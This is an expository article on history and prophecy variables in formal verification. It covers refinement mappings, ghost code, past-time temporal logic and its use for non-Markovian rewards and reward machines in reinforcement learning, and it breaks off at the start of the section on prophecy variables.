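# History and prophecy variables: extra state for stating requirements about the past and the future

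## Specifications, traces and variables that exist only for the proof

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements. The proof works on a description of the system's variables, their initial values and how they can change. Often the description is accurate but the proof still cannot be completed, because it depends on something that happened earlier and is not recorded in the present state, or on something that has yet to happen. The standard remedy is to add a variable to the description. A *history variable* records what has happened so far, and a *prophecy variable* predicts something that will happen later. Both are *auxiliary variables*, meaning that they exist only for the proof. They do not have to be built into the system, and adding them must not change its observable behavior.

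History variables go back to the 1970s, when researchers began to write proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) introduced prophecy variables.

### States, traces and properties

A *state* assigns a value to every variable. A *trace*, which Lamport calls a *behaviour*, is the sequence of states that one run of a system passes through. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) starts with a clock that displays only the hour. Its one variable, *hr*, takes the values 12, 1, 2 and so on.

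Suppose a second clock also displays minutes. Between any two changes of *hr*, there are 59 steps in which the minute display changes and *hr* stays the same. If a description of the hour clock required *hr* to change at every step, it would wrongly rule out a world that contains a minute display. So a description has to permit *stuttering steps*, which change none of the variables under discussion, and two traces that differ only by stuttering count as the same. Lamport and Merz take every trace to be infinite, so a system that has halted stutters forever.

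A *trace property* is a requirement that each individual trace either meets or fails. Mathematically, it is the set of traces that meet it. Two kinds matter most.

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens. If a trace violates it, some finite beginning of the trace already contains the violation, and no continuation can undo it. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning can violate it, because every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. In Abadi and Lamport's queue example, the requirement that elements leave the queue in the order they entered, with none skipped, is a safety property. The requirement that an attempt to add an element to a queue with room in it eventually succeeds is a liveness property. Some properties are neither, but every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and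 a liveness property.

Requirements need facts to talk about. A *label*, or atomic proposition, is a true-or-false fact attached to each step of a trace.

### An agent that takes orders

Suppose an agent runs a shop's order desk. Customers place orders, the agent accepts or declines each one, and some steps after an acceptance the customer either pays or cancels. Here is a short trace with two labels at each step. Both labels describe the order that arrives at that step, and by convention both are false if none arrives.

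| Step | Event | "This customer has cancelled before" | "This order will be cancelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana orders a lamp; the agent accepts | false | true |
| 2 | Ben orders a chair; the agent accepts | false | false |
| 3 | Ana cancels the lamp | false | false |
| 4 | Ana orders a desk; the agent accepts | true | false |
| 5 | Ben pays for the chair | false | false |
| 6 | Ana pays for the desk | false | false |

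The label about the past is true at step 4 because Ana cancelled at step 3, so it can be filled in at step 4 from a record of the earlier steps. The label about the future is true at step 1 because of the same cancellation, which has not happened yet. If Ana had paid for the lamp instead, this second label would have been false at step 1, even though the step itself would have been identical.

A requirement can use either label. "The agent never accepts an order from a customer who has cancelled before" is a safety property, and this trace violates it at step 4. "The agent never accepts an order that will be cancelled" is also a safety property. The agent violates it by accepting the order at step 1, but the violation can't be detected until step 3. "Every accepted order ends in payment or cancellation" is a liveness property.

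When the agent learns how to behave from rewards, the usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and of the *reward*, a number. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A *policy* is a rule that picks the agent's actions, possibly at random. A *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected total. At the order desk, the state would hold the open orders, the actions would be to accept and to decline, and a payment might bring +10 and a cancellation −4. With γ = 0.9, a payment three steps after the acceptance is worth 7.29 at the moment of accepting. An MDP and a policy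 together give a probability for each set of traces, whereas a plain specification only sorts traces into permitted and forbidden.

### State machines and what an observer can see

The usual way to describe a set of infinite traces is a *state machine*, which consists of a condition on the initial state and a condition on pairs of successive states that determines which steps are legal. For the hour clock, the initial condition is *hr* = 12, and a step takes 12 to 1 and any other value to the next higher one. Stuttering is always legal, so a state machine alone can never make the clock move, since a clock stuck at 7 forever only stutters. State machines express safety, so to require progress, the author of a *specification* adds a separate liveness condition.

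A specification also tends to include state that no one can observe. The natural specification of a queue, for example, mentions the list of elements waiting in it, which is invisible from outside. Variables that an observer sees are *external*, and the others are *internal*. The specification constrains only the external ones. It permits a sequence of external states if some choice of values for the internal variables at each step makes the complete trace legal, with stuttering steps inserted where necessary. In logical notation, this is an existential quantifier over an internal variable's whole sequence of values, and it is called *hiding* the variable.

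A specification S1 implements a specification S2 if the externally visible traces that S1 permits are a subset of those that S2 permits. The relation is useful because any trace property of the external variables that holds for all traces of S2 then also holds for all traces of S1. S1 is usually more detailed than S2 and closer to a real program, but the definition does not require this. Two specifications can implement each other, in which case they are equivalent.

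To prove the inclusion, we must show that for every trace of S1, we can choose internal values for S2 at each step that make the visible part of the trace legal in S2. The value needed at one step can depend on the entire infinite run of S1, and arguments about entire infinite runs are hard to get right.

### Refinement mappings

The proof is much easier when the internal state of S2 at each moment depends only on the state of S1 at that moment. A single function from states to states, called a *refinement mapping*, is then enough, and it reduces a claim about infinite sequences to claims about single states and single steps. It generalises the "abstraction function" that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed in 1972 for sequential programs, as Lamport and Merz (2017) recall in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, a manual for users of Lamport's specification language.

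*Prophecy Made Simple* illustrates the idea with a system that receives integers one at a time and, after each, outputs the average of all the integers so far. It has two external variables. The variable *in* holds the special value *rdy* while the system waits for an integer, and holds the integer once it arrives. The variable *out* holds the latest average and starts at 0.

The internal variables of Specification A are *num*, the number of outputs so far, and *sum*, the total of the inputs averaged in the latest output. An input step changes *in* from *rdy* to some integer and changes nothing else. An output step adds *in* to *sum*, adds 1 to *num*, sets *out* to the new *sum* divided by the new *num*, and resets *in* to *rdy*.

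Specification B does the same thing wastefully. Its one internal variable, *seq*, holds the complete list of inputs. An input step appends the new integer to *seq*. An output step sets *out* to the sum of *seq* divided by its length and leaves *seq* unchanged.

To show that B implements A, we need values of *num* and *sum* for each trace of B. They are the length and total of *seq*, except between an input step and the next output step, when the newest integer is left out. B stores an integer at the input step, whereas A counts it only at the output step.

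- If *in* = *rdy*, then *num* is the length of *seq* and *sum* is its total.
- Otherwise, *num* and *sum* are the length and total of *seq* without its last element.

For the inputs 3 and −2, a run of B and the values that the mapping assigns look like this:

| *in* | *out* | *seq* (in B) | *num* (mapped) | *sum* (mapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rdy | 0 | empty | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| rdy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
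| −2 | 3 | 3, −2 | 1 | 3 |
| rdy | 1/2 | 3, −2 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the *seq* column leaves a legal run of A. Two conditions on the state machines are enough to show that this holds for every run.

The condition on initial states is that every initial state of B maps to an initial state of A. It holds because an empty *seq* gives *num* = *sum* = 0.

Every legal step of B must map to a legal step of A or to a stuttering step. For an input step, the new *seq* without its last element is the old *seq*, so the mapped *num* and *sum* do not change, as A requires. For an output step, the mapped *num* rises by 1, from the length of *seq* less one to the full length. The mapped *sum* rises by the last element of *seq*, and A requires it to rise by *in*.

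The two are equal in every state that B can reach, but not in every state. The definition of an output step allows the step to start from a nonsensical state in which *seq* ends in 5 while *in* is 42. Lamport and Merz say that many readers will convince themselves of the step condition without noticing this, and that those readers are wrong. The proof needs an *invariant*, a statement true in every reachable state. Here the invariant is that *seq* is a finite list of integers and that, whenever *in* is not *rdy*, the list is not empty and its last element equals *in*. We prove the invariant by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. We then need the step condition only for states that satisfy the invariant. In their June 2020 draft, the invariant also requires *out* to be an integer, which is evidently a mistake, since 1/2 is an output in the draft's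 own example.

In general, the mapping must meet two more conditions. It must leave the external variables unchanged, which it does here by construction, and it must take traces that satisfy one specification's liveness condition to traces that satisfy the other's. Only this last condition concerns whole traces.

### When there is no mapping

B implements A, and A also implements B, since the two permit exactly the same visible traces. But no mapping from A to B can prove that A implements B, because it would have to compute *seq* from *in*, *out*, *num* and *sum*. Whether A receives the inputs 3 and −2 or the inputs 0 and 1, it ends with *in* = *rdy*, *out* = 1/2, *num* = 2 and *sum* = 1. B requires a different *seq* in each case, so no function of those four variables can give the right value in both.

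The definition of implementation lets the hidden values depend on the whole run, but a refinement mapping determines them from the current state alone. A correct implementation can therefore lack a refinement mapping when the needed information is elsewhere in the run. Abadi and Lamport give three reasons why this happens, each with a small example.

The abstract specification may store more about the past than the concrete one. Suppose it calls for a three-bit clock, which counts from 0 to 7 and starts over, and a display of one or more of the clock's lowest bits. A device with no internal state that shows 0, 1, 0, 1 forever implements this, because its output matches the lowest bit of such a clock. But a mapping would have to assign one fixed clock value to each displayed value, so the imagined clock would alternate between two values instead of running through all eight. A history variable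 supplies the missing information about the past; a count of the steps so far, modulo eight, is enough. The same problem arises at the order desk if the abstract specification keeps a list of customers who have cancelled and the concrete one does not.

Alternatively, the abstract specification may make a choice earlier than it needs to. Abadi and Lamport imagine two systems that each display ten arbitrary values in sequence. The abstract system chooses all ten before displaying the first, while the concrete one chooses each value as it displays it. No observer could tell the systems apart. But at the start the abstract system's internal state already contains ten values, and the concrete system has no internal state from which to read them. A prophecy variable supplies them by predicting the values still to come. At the order desk, the abstract specification might have each customer decide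 whether to cancel when they order, while the concrete one has them decide later. The mapping would then need to know at step 1 whether Ana will cancel, so the prophecy variable would predict whether her order will be cancelled.

The remaining problem is a difference in speed. Suppose two clocks show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The fine clock advances by one second at each step, the coarse clock by ten. We can map the fine clock to the coarse one by rounding the time down to a multiple of ten seconds, which turns nine steps out of ten into stuttering steps. No mapping exists in the other direction. The coarse clock can change its minute display every six steps, and a function applied state by state cannot lengthen the run, so the mapped run would also change its minutes every six steps. The fine clock needs 59 hidden steps between visible changes. The solution is to add a variable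 that slows the coarse clock down with extra stuttering steps. Abadi and Lamport defined their prophecy variables so that they could also do this. Lamport and Merz later found it more convenient to have a separate kind, which they call *stuttering variables*.

In each case the solution is to put information about other moments of the run into the present state, so that a mapping can use it. This always works when the specifications satisfy the three hypotheses of Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem.

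### What makes a variable auxiliary

Adding variables to a specification is risky in an obvious way. If the new variable changes what the system can do, then a proof about the enlarged specification tells us nothing about the original one. So there has to be a test. Write S for the original specification, and Sᵃ for the specification after someone has added the variable *a*. Then *a* is auxiliary if hiding it gives back the original:

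∃*a* : Sᵃ is equivalent to S.

This equivalence consists of two inclusions, which Lamport and Merz state for the state machines because the liveness condition is the same on both sides. Every trace of Sᵃ must be a trace of S, and every trace of S must become a trace of Sᵃ once we insert suitable stuttering steps and give *a* suitable values. Proving that Sᵃ implements an abstract specification therefore proves that S does, provided *a* is not one of the abstract specification's external variables.

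In the order desk example, we can add a variable *c* that holds the set of customers who have cancelled. It starts empty, and each cancellation adds the customer's name. Any trace of the original extends to a trace with *c* in exactly one way, and dropping *c* gives the original trace back, so *c* is auxiliary. If the agent now declines every order from a customer in *c*, the trace in which the agent accepts Ana's order for a desk at step 4 is no longer possible. The second inclusion fails, and *c* is no longer auxiliary. The online guide Learn TLA+, on its page *Auxiliary Variables*, gives the rule of thumb that the behaviour in a specification should not depend on a history variable, and that if it does, the variable is part of the machine and ought to count as a real one.

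The rule is a sound test for history variables, but it does not extend to auxiliary variables in general. A prediction is useful only if later steps agree with it, so a specification with a prophecy variable contains steps that are legal only when the variable has a certain value. Hiding the variable still loses no traces, because every original trace has some assignment of correct predictions. The criterion is that the set of visible traces stays the same, however the variable takes part in individual steps.

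### From auxiliary variables to ghost code

Researchers on parallel programs came to these ideas from a narrower problem. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, extended Hoare's proof method to parallel processes that share variables. The person writing a proof puts an assertion before and after each statement of each process, then checks that no step of any other process can make one of those assertions false.

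In one of their examples, *x* starts at 0 and two processes run, one adding 1 to *x* and the other adding 2. The proof that *x* ends at 3 needs no extra variables, because the value of *x* shows which processes have already taken their steps. It is 0 or 2 just before the process that adds 1 takes its step, and 0 or 1 just before the other process does.

If both processes add 1, the method cannot prove the obvious fact that *x* ends at 2. The natural assertion before each process's step is "*x* is 0 or 1". But when *x* is 1, the assertions don't rule out that the other process has yet to take its step, which would make *x* equal 2. Widening the assertion to admit 2 leads to the same problem with 3, and so on.

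We can prove that *x* ends at 2 by adding two variables, *y* and *z*, both 0 at the start. One process sets *y* to 1 in the same indivisible step in which it adds to *x*, and the other does the same with *z*. Then *x* = *y* + *z* holds throughout, and *y* and *z* are both 1 at the end, so *x* is 2. We can then delete *y* and *z* by a rule of Owicki and Gries. A set of variables is auxiliary for a program if they appear only in assignments to variables in that set, and a result proved with auxiliary variables holds without them as long as the result does not mention them.

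This condition applies to the text of a program, whereas Lamport and Merz's applies to sets of traces. The textual condition is stricter but easier to check. Malkis and Mauborgne, in *On the Strength of Owicki-Gries for Resources*, explain the intuition behind it in terms of traces: removing the auxiliary variables from every trace should give the same result whether or not the statements that involve them are first deleted from the program.

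Owicki and Gries observed that such variables typically record the history of execution or mark which part of a program is running, and they credited a 1973 paper by M. Clint on coroutines as the earliest they had found. Lamport had worked out an equivalent method independently, but disliked the second use. *Control Predicates Are Better Than Dummy Variables For Reasoning About Program Control* (Lamport, 1988) argues that authors should refer to a process's position explicitly. In one of its examples, a short proof that does so has no direct translation into added variables, though Lamport concedes that Jayadev Misra later found a different, equally simple proof that uses them. Lamport saw more value in recording history. In a later comment on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport's own paper on the method, Lamport wrote that "dummy variables" do more than avoid talk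 of positions, because they also capture history and so allow reasoning about whole runs within a proof made of assertions.

Prophecy variables also came out of this work. By the mid-1980s it was well known that a refinement mapping might need history variables. According to Lamport's recollection of his paper with Abadi, a colleague, Jim Saxe, then found a simple example for which history variables were not enough, and handled it with a more complicated rule for mappings. Lamport realized that the ordinary rule would be enough with a new kind of dummy variable that predicts the future.

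Modern *ghost code* descends from the textual condition. *The spirit of ghost code* (2016), by Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich, defines it as a part of a program that serves only for specification and that one can erase without any observable difference in the outcome. Ghost code must not alter ordinary data. It must also terminate, because a ghost loop that ran forever would keep the real program from finishing, so erasing it would change the outcome. *Predictable Verification using Intrinsic Definitions* (2024) describes the erasure as a projection that removes all ghost statements and the ghost inputs and outputs of procedures, leaving a plain user program.

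Several languages have compilers that can remove variables used only in proofs. In SPARK, a language for high-assurance software, a programmer can save the initial value of a counter in a ghost variable and later assert that the counter has grown. AdaCore's course *Ghost Code* notes that the compiler can discard the variable and its assignments, and that assigning a ghost variable to an ordinary one is an error. According to the manual page *Erasure and the Ghost Effect*, the compiler for F*, a language in which programs and proofs are written in the same file, also removes every ghost part. Rosain, Sozeau and Winterhalter (2025), in *A Ghost Sort for Proof-Relevant yet Erased Data in Rocq and MetaRocq*, add a comparable category to the proof assistant Rocq for data that matter to a proof but are removed from the program extracted from it.

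The terminology for these variables is inconsistent. Lamport's 1988 paper uses "dummy variables" and lists "auxiliary", "ghost" and "thought" variables as synonyms. Apt and Olderog's survey *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) uses "auxiliary" and mentions that other researchers occasionally use "ghost". According to Rinard and Gadient's *Dataflow Analysis With Prophecy and History Variables* (2020), various communities have called history variables "auxiliary" or "ghost" variables. Lamport and Merz also treat "ghost" as an old name for history variables, but they use "auxiliary" for a family that includes history, prophecy and stuttering variables. *A beginner guide to Iris, Coq and separation logic* (2021), an introduction to a framework for proofs about concurrent programs, uses "ghost state", which it says was originally called auxiliary variables. In that framework, ghost state also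 describes what a thread knows about shared data and what rights it has to change them.

In Owicki and Gries's sense, an "auxiliary" variable cannot influence the run at all, which excludes prophecy variables of Abadi and Lamport's kind. Lamport and Merz use the word in a wider sense that includes them. This wider sense, with "ghost" as a synonym for "auxiliary" and "history" kept for variables that record the past, is the one that fits the test by hiding.

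## History variables: recording the past

The test by hiding compares two sets of infinite traces, and checking it directly is about as hard as the problem auxiliary variables are meant to solve. For history variables, Abadi and Lamport replace this test with five conditions that mostly concern single states and single steps.

The original specification is S = (Σ, F, N, L), where Σ is the set of states, F the set of initial states, N the set of legal steps (pairs of states), and L the supplementary condition, which usually expresses liveness. The enlarged specification is Sʰ = (Σʰ, Fʰ, Nʰ, Lʰ). Its states are pairs (s, h), where s is an original state and h is a value of the new variable.

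| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Σʰ ⊆ Σ × H, for some set H | A new state is an old state together with a value from H |
| H2 | {s : (s, h) ∈ Fʰ for some h} = F | Dropping h from the new initial states gives exactly the old ones |
| H3 | If ((s, h), (s′, h′)) ∈ Nʰ, then (s, s′) ∈ N or s = s′ | A new step is an old step with h attached, or it changes nothing but h |
| H4 | If (s, s′) ∈ N and (s, h) ∈ Σʰ, then ((s, h), (s′, h′)) ∈ Nʰ for some h′ | Whatever value h has, every old step is still possible |
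| H5 | Lʰ = the traces that lie in L once h is dropped | The liveness condition ignores h |

H3 keeps the new variable from adding behavior, and H4 keeps it from removing any. At the order desk, the set *c* of customers who have cancelled satisfies H4, because *c* has a next value whatever step the system takes. Requiring the agent to decline those customers' orders would violate H4.

H4 can also fail by accident. The alternating display that implements a three-bit clock needs a count of steps modulo eight. This count satisfies H4 because 0 follows 7. If the count ran from 0 to 7 and then had no next value, it would violate H4, and the display would have to stop after seven changes.

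### Why the conditions are enough

Abadi and Lamport prove that if H1 to H5 hold, S and Sʰ permit the same visible traces. It is simple to show that S permits every visible trace of Sʰ. Deleting h from each state of a trace of Sʰ gives a sequence that starts in an initial state of S by H2, takes only legal or stuttering steps by H3, and satisfies L by H5.

To prove the other inclusion, we take a trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … of S and find a value of h for every state in it. By H2, there is an h₀ that makes (s₀, h₀) an initial state of Sʰ. If we have values up to hᵢ, then (sᵢ, hᵢ) is a state of Sʰ, so by H4 there is an hᵢ₊₁ that makes the next step legal. If the next step only stutters, h keeps its value. By induction, every state in the infinite trace gets a value, and by H5 the resulting trace satisfies the liveness requirement of Sʰ.

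The induction works because H4 guarantees a matching step from every enlarged state. If it did so only for some values of h, the choice made at step 3 could leave step 10 without a match, and the proof would have to go back and choose again. Under H4, no choice depends on later steps or needs revising.

H4 requires only that h have at least one next value, so it also admits a variable that takes arbitrary values. Lamport and Merz give a narrower recipe. It adds an equation h = *f* to the initial condition, where *f* is an expression in the ordinary variables, and an equation h′ = *F* to each kind of step. Here h′ is the next value of h, and *F* may use the ordinary variables before and after the step and the old value of h. As a result, h has exactly one value at each point of a trace. Lamport and Merz point out in their TLA+ manual that the recipe's conditions are purely syntactic, so the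 author of a specification can check them by reading it.

The recipe leaves the liveness condition unchanged, as H5 requires. The result can look odd because a condition such as "if a reply stays possible, the server eventually replies" still refers to the reply step without h. The manual shows that rewriting the condition to refer to the enlarged step gives an equivalent specification.

### Recovering the list of inputs

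The averaging example had no mapping from A, which stores only the number and total of the inputs, to B, which stores the whole list *seq*. Lamport and Merz add to A a history variable h that starts as the empty list. An input step appends the new integer to h, and an output step leaves h unchanged. The mapping sets *seq* equal to h.

The initial states match, since both lists are empty. Input steps match too, since B requires *seq* to gain the new integer and h gains it. Output steps take more work. A computes the new average as (*sum* + *in*) / (*num* + 1), whereas B requires the total of *seq* divided by its length. The two are equal because of an invariant:

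- If *in* = *rdy*, then *num* is the length of h and *sum* is its total.
- Otherwise, the length of h is *num* + 1 and its total is *sum* + *in*.

These equations are the ones that defined *num* and *sum* in the earlier refinement mapping from B to A. Here *num* and *sum* already exist, so we prove the equations by induction. An input step leads from the first case to the second, because h gains one element, equal to *in*. An output step leads back to the first case, because A adds *in* to *sum* and 1 to *num* while h stays the same.

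Adding h makes the inputs 3 and −2 lead to a different state from the inputs 0 and 1, which is the only distinction the mapping lacked.

The list h grows forever, but this is not a problem in a proof. Lamport and Merz say that information about the past sometimes makes an abstract specification simpler, though they grant that one could argue B is a poor one because it stores a list that no implementation needs. They also use history variables where no mapping is involved. For example, the requirement that one kind of action come before another is about a whole trace. Adding a variable that records which actions have occurred turns the requirement into an invariant, which concerns one state at a time.

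### Compiling statements about the past

Inventing a history variable for each requirement takes some thought. For many requirements, a mechanical procedure can do this instead if their author writes them in *past-time linear temporal logic*, which adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not". Whether a formula is true at a given step of a trace depends only on the trace up to that step.

- "Previously *f*" is true if there is a preceding step and *f* was true at it. At the first step it is always false.
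- "*f* since *g*" is true if *g* was true at some step, possibly the present one, and *f* has been true at every step after that.

Other operators can be defined from these. "Once *f*" means that *f* is true now or was true at some earlier step, and it can be written as "true since *f*". The order desk's label about the past for Ana is "Ana orders, and previously once Ana cancelled".

The definition of "since" refers to the entire past, but an identity reduces it to the present step and the one before:

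*f* since *g* = *g* or (*f* and previously (*f* since *g*)).

"*f* since *g*" is true now exactly when either *g* is true now, or *f* is true now and "*f* since *g*" was true one step ago. So one stored bit, the formula's previous value, is enough to compute its present value. For example, "Ana has not cancelled since paying" becomes true when Ana pays, becomes false when she cancels, and otherwise keeps its value.

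*Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) turns the identity into a general procedure. The procedure puts "previously" in front of every subformula whose main operator is temporal, unless the subformula already starts with "previously". Each result becomes a true-or-false *temporal variable*. Because of the added "previously", the values at one step determine the variable's value at the next.

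Their example is the formula "once (*p* since (*q* or previously *r*))". It produces three bits:

- t₁ = previously once (*p* since (*q* or previously *r*))
- t₂ = previously (*p* since (*q* or previously *r*))
- t₃ = previously *r*

Applying the identity for each operator turns the whole formula into

*q* or t₃ or (*p* and t₂) or t₁,

which mentions only the stored bits and the present values of *p* and *q*. The bits start out false. At each step, the next t₃ is the present *r*, the next t₂ is the present value of "*q* or t₃ or (*p* and t₂)", and the next t₁ is the present value of the whole formula. Here is a short run in which *q* is false throughout:

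| Step | *p* | *r* | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | false | true | false | false | true |

Each bit has a fixed initial value and exactly one next value in every situation, so the bits satisfy H1 to H4 and are history variables in Abadi and Lamport's sense.

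The procedure never adds more bits than the formula has temporal operators, but it can add more than it needs to. In this example, t₂ is unnecessary because t₁ is true whenever t₂ is, so the value of the formula never depends on t₂ and two bits would be enough. Bacchus and colleagues do not claim that their construction is minimal.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Bacchus and colleagues wanted these bits for planning, because many natural goals call for rewards that depend on more than an MDP's present state and action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether to reward a pill taken now depends on when the patient took the last one.

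A *decision process with non-Markovian rewards* has states, actions and transition probabilities like an ordinary MDP, but its reward at each step is a function of the whole sequence of states so far. The efficient methods for solving MDPs do not directly apply to it, because they assume that each state has a single value, and here the value of a state depends on how the process got there.

The remedy is to build an *equivalent MDP* with enlarged states, each of which consists of an original state and some information about the past. The definition, which Thiébaux and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, uses a function τ that takes each enlarged state to its original state. It has four parts:

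1. τ takes the initial enlarged state to the original initial state.
2. An enlarged state offers the same actions as its original state.
3. Suppose the original process can move from s₁ to s₂. Then each enlarged version of s₁ has exactly one successor that is a version of s₂, and every action leads there with its original probability.
4. Along any run, the reward of each enlarged state equals the reward that the original process gives for the sequence of states so far.

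The third part is a stricter version of H4. Abadi and Lamport require at least one matching step, which is enough if only the set of possible traces matters. When steps have probabilities, there must be exactly one, so that the runs of the two processes correspond one to one and have the same probabilities. Any policy for the equivalent MDP then gives a history-dependent policy for the original process with the same expected total reward, and an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other.

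Thiébaux and colleagues work through a process with two states. In the initial state *p* is false, and the agent can take action *a*, which makes *p* true with probability 0.1, or action *b*, which does so with probability 0.5. In the other state *p* is true, and the agent can stay or go back. The agent receives a reward, say 1, the first time *p* is true and never again. In past-time logic the condition for the reward is "*p*, and not previously once *p*", so one extra bit that records whether *p* was true before is enough. Adding this bit to the two original states gives four enlarged states.

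| Enlarged state | *p* now | *p* before | Reward | Next state if *p* is then true | Next state if *p* is then false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀′ (initial) | false | no | 0 | s₁′ | s₀′ |
| s₁′ | true | no | 1 | s₃′ | s₂′ |
| s₂′ | false | yes | 0 | s₃′ | s₂′ |
| s₃′ | true | yes | 0 | s₃′ | s₂′ |

An ordinary algorithm can now solve the problem. With γ = 0.9, always choosing *b* in s₀′ gives an expected total of 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, while always choosing *a* gives 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. The agent's actions after the first reward don't affect the total. Without the bit, the designer would have to attach the reward to the state in which *p* is true. The best policy would then be to go to that state and stay there, for a total of 10 counted from arrival, which is not what the designer wanted.

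The bit is auxiliary to the environment because it changes no transition probability. But the policy may depend on it, so whoever trains or runs the agent must compute and store it, which isn't necessary for the list h in the averaging proof.

### What the memory costs

Each added bit can double the number of states. If the reward depends on whether *f* was true exactly *k* steps ago, even the smallest equivalent MDP may need *k* extra bits, because each of the last *k* values of *f* will later determine the reward. For *k* = 20, that is about a million versions of each original state. A small change to the requirement can greatly reduce the number of states. Whether *f* was true at some point in the last 20 steps depends only on how long ago *f* was last true, which a counter with 21 values can hold, though the general procedure would still create 20 bits.

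The amount of history that matters can also vary from state to state. Another example from Thiébaux and colleagues rewards the agent whenever *q* is true and *p* was true two steps earlier. If *p* becomes true while *q* is false, no action can ever make *q* true, so no reward can follow and there is no point in storing earlier values of *p*. The 1996 method of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove detects such cases by analysing all the states in advance, which can take time and space exponential in the length of the reward formulas. Their 1997 method attaches the same bits to every state and relies on the planning algorithm to ignore the irrelevant ones. The algorithm can also ignore history that matters in principle but not under a good policy. Suppose an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of the order. If the weather makes any delivery too risky, the optimal policy does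 not depend on when the order came in.

This does not always help. Suppose the reward requires *q* now and *p* exactly *n* steps ago, and some action makes *q* true at an unpredictable time within the next *n* steps. To decide when to take that action, the agent may need to know at which of the last *n* steps *p* was true. Bacchus and colleagues warn that every decision tree for the agent's policy may be exponentially large in *n*.

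The logic is limited too. A *regular* language is a set of finite sequences that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Past-time formulas can express only the *star-free* regular languages, which are those built from single symbols with union, complement and concatenation, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The logic therefore cannot count in cycles. No past-time formula expresses "*p* has been true at every step, and the number of steps is even", and none expresses the count modulo eight in Abadi and Lamport's clock example. A history variable can easily record either count. For example, a bit that flips at every step records whether the number of steps is even, and it satisfies all five conditions.

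Other requirements cannot be tracked with any finite memory. For example, rewarding an agent for taking some number of steps to the left and then the same number to the right requires counting the steps to the left, and that count has no upper limit. H1 lets h range over an infinite set, so a proof can use an unbounded counter just as it can use an unbounded list. Adding the counter to an MDP makes the number of states infinite.

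### Reward machines

A designer can also specify the memory directly as an automaton, without writing a logical formula. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea as the *reward machine*, which has a finite set of states, including an initial one. At each step it reads which labels are true, moves to a next state that depends on those labels and its current state, and outputs a reward that depends on the move. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. In its formulation, the agent learns a policy over pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. The reward is Markovian over these pairs, though it may depend on history if we consider only s.

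Two machine states are enough to reward the first occurrence of *p*. The machine stays in u₀ while *p* is false. When *p* is true, it moves to u₁ with a reward of 1, then stays there with a reward of 0. Only three pairs of environment and machine states can occur, one fewer than before, because the reward is now attached to the transition and the first *p* needs no separate state. Reward machines can also count in cycles, so they can express requirements that past-time formulas cannot.

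The machine state is a history variable. It has exactly one next value for any given labels, and it has no effect on the environment. If an action took the environment from s to s′, it would have done so in any machine state. The agent can therefore learn more efficiently by using one observation to update its estimates for all the machine states, including those the machine was not in. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) describes these as counterfactual updates.

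*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola et al., 2026) uses such machines for tasks with continuous quantities. In its warehouse example, a robot has to pick up a box and then deliver it. The label for the first part requires that the robot is within a distance *r* of the box, and that the box has the right identification code and weighs less than 10. The designer writes these conditions directly into a temporal formula, and a general-purpose solver evaluates them, so nobody has to program each label separately. The formula is in a future-time logic, but the resulting automaton reads the trace forwards, one step at a time.

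These rewards are rare because the robot earns nothing until it completes a stage. Olivieri and colleagues therefore combine counterfactual updates with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. The combination appeared to do better than counterfactual updates alone on continuous-control tasks with complex goals.

In those examples the designer knows which part of the past matters. *Temporal-Causal Inference* considers an agent that has to learn this from data. The reward depends only on the present, but the effect of an action depends on history through a temporal formula hidden from the agent. The agent has to infer the corresponding automaton, and the baseline is an agent that knows the automaton from the start.

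A standard reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent a noisy reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent mines gold or platinum and receives a reward when it reaches a marketplace. The machine's state records which metal the agent found, and its outputs are probability distributions, so the reward can vary at random.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it is also restricted to regular languages. Several extensions give it more memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, which are enough to express any reward condition whose satisfying sequences a computer program could list. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can change only at the top. With a stack, the machine can handle the task with equal numbers of steps left and right. It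 adds an item for each step to the left, removes one for each step to the right, and gives the reward when the stack is empty.

A policy that depends on the entire stack has infinitely many situations to distinguish, so *Pushdown Reward Machines* also considers policies that can see only part of it. The best of these generally gets less reward than the best full-stack policy. The paper gives a procedure for checking whether the restriction reduces the reward for a given MDP and machine.

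## Prophecy variables: predicting the future

A history variable can record only what has already happened in a run. The correctness proof for a queue that Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing published in 1987 also depends on what happens later in the run.

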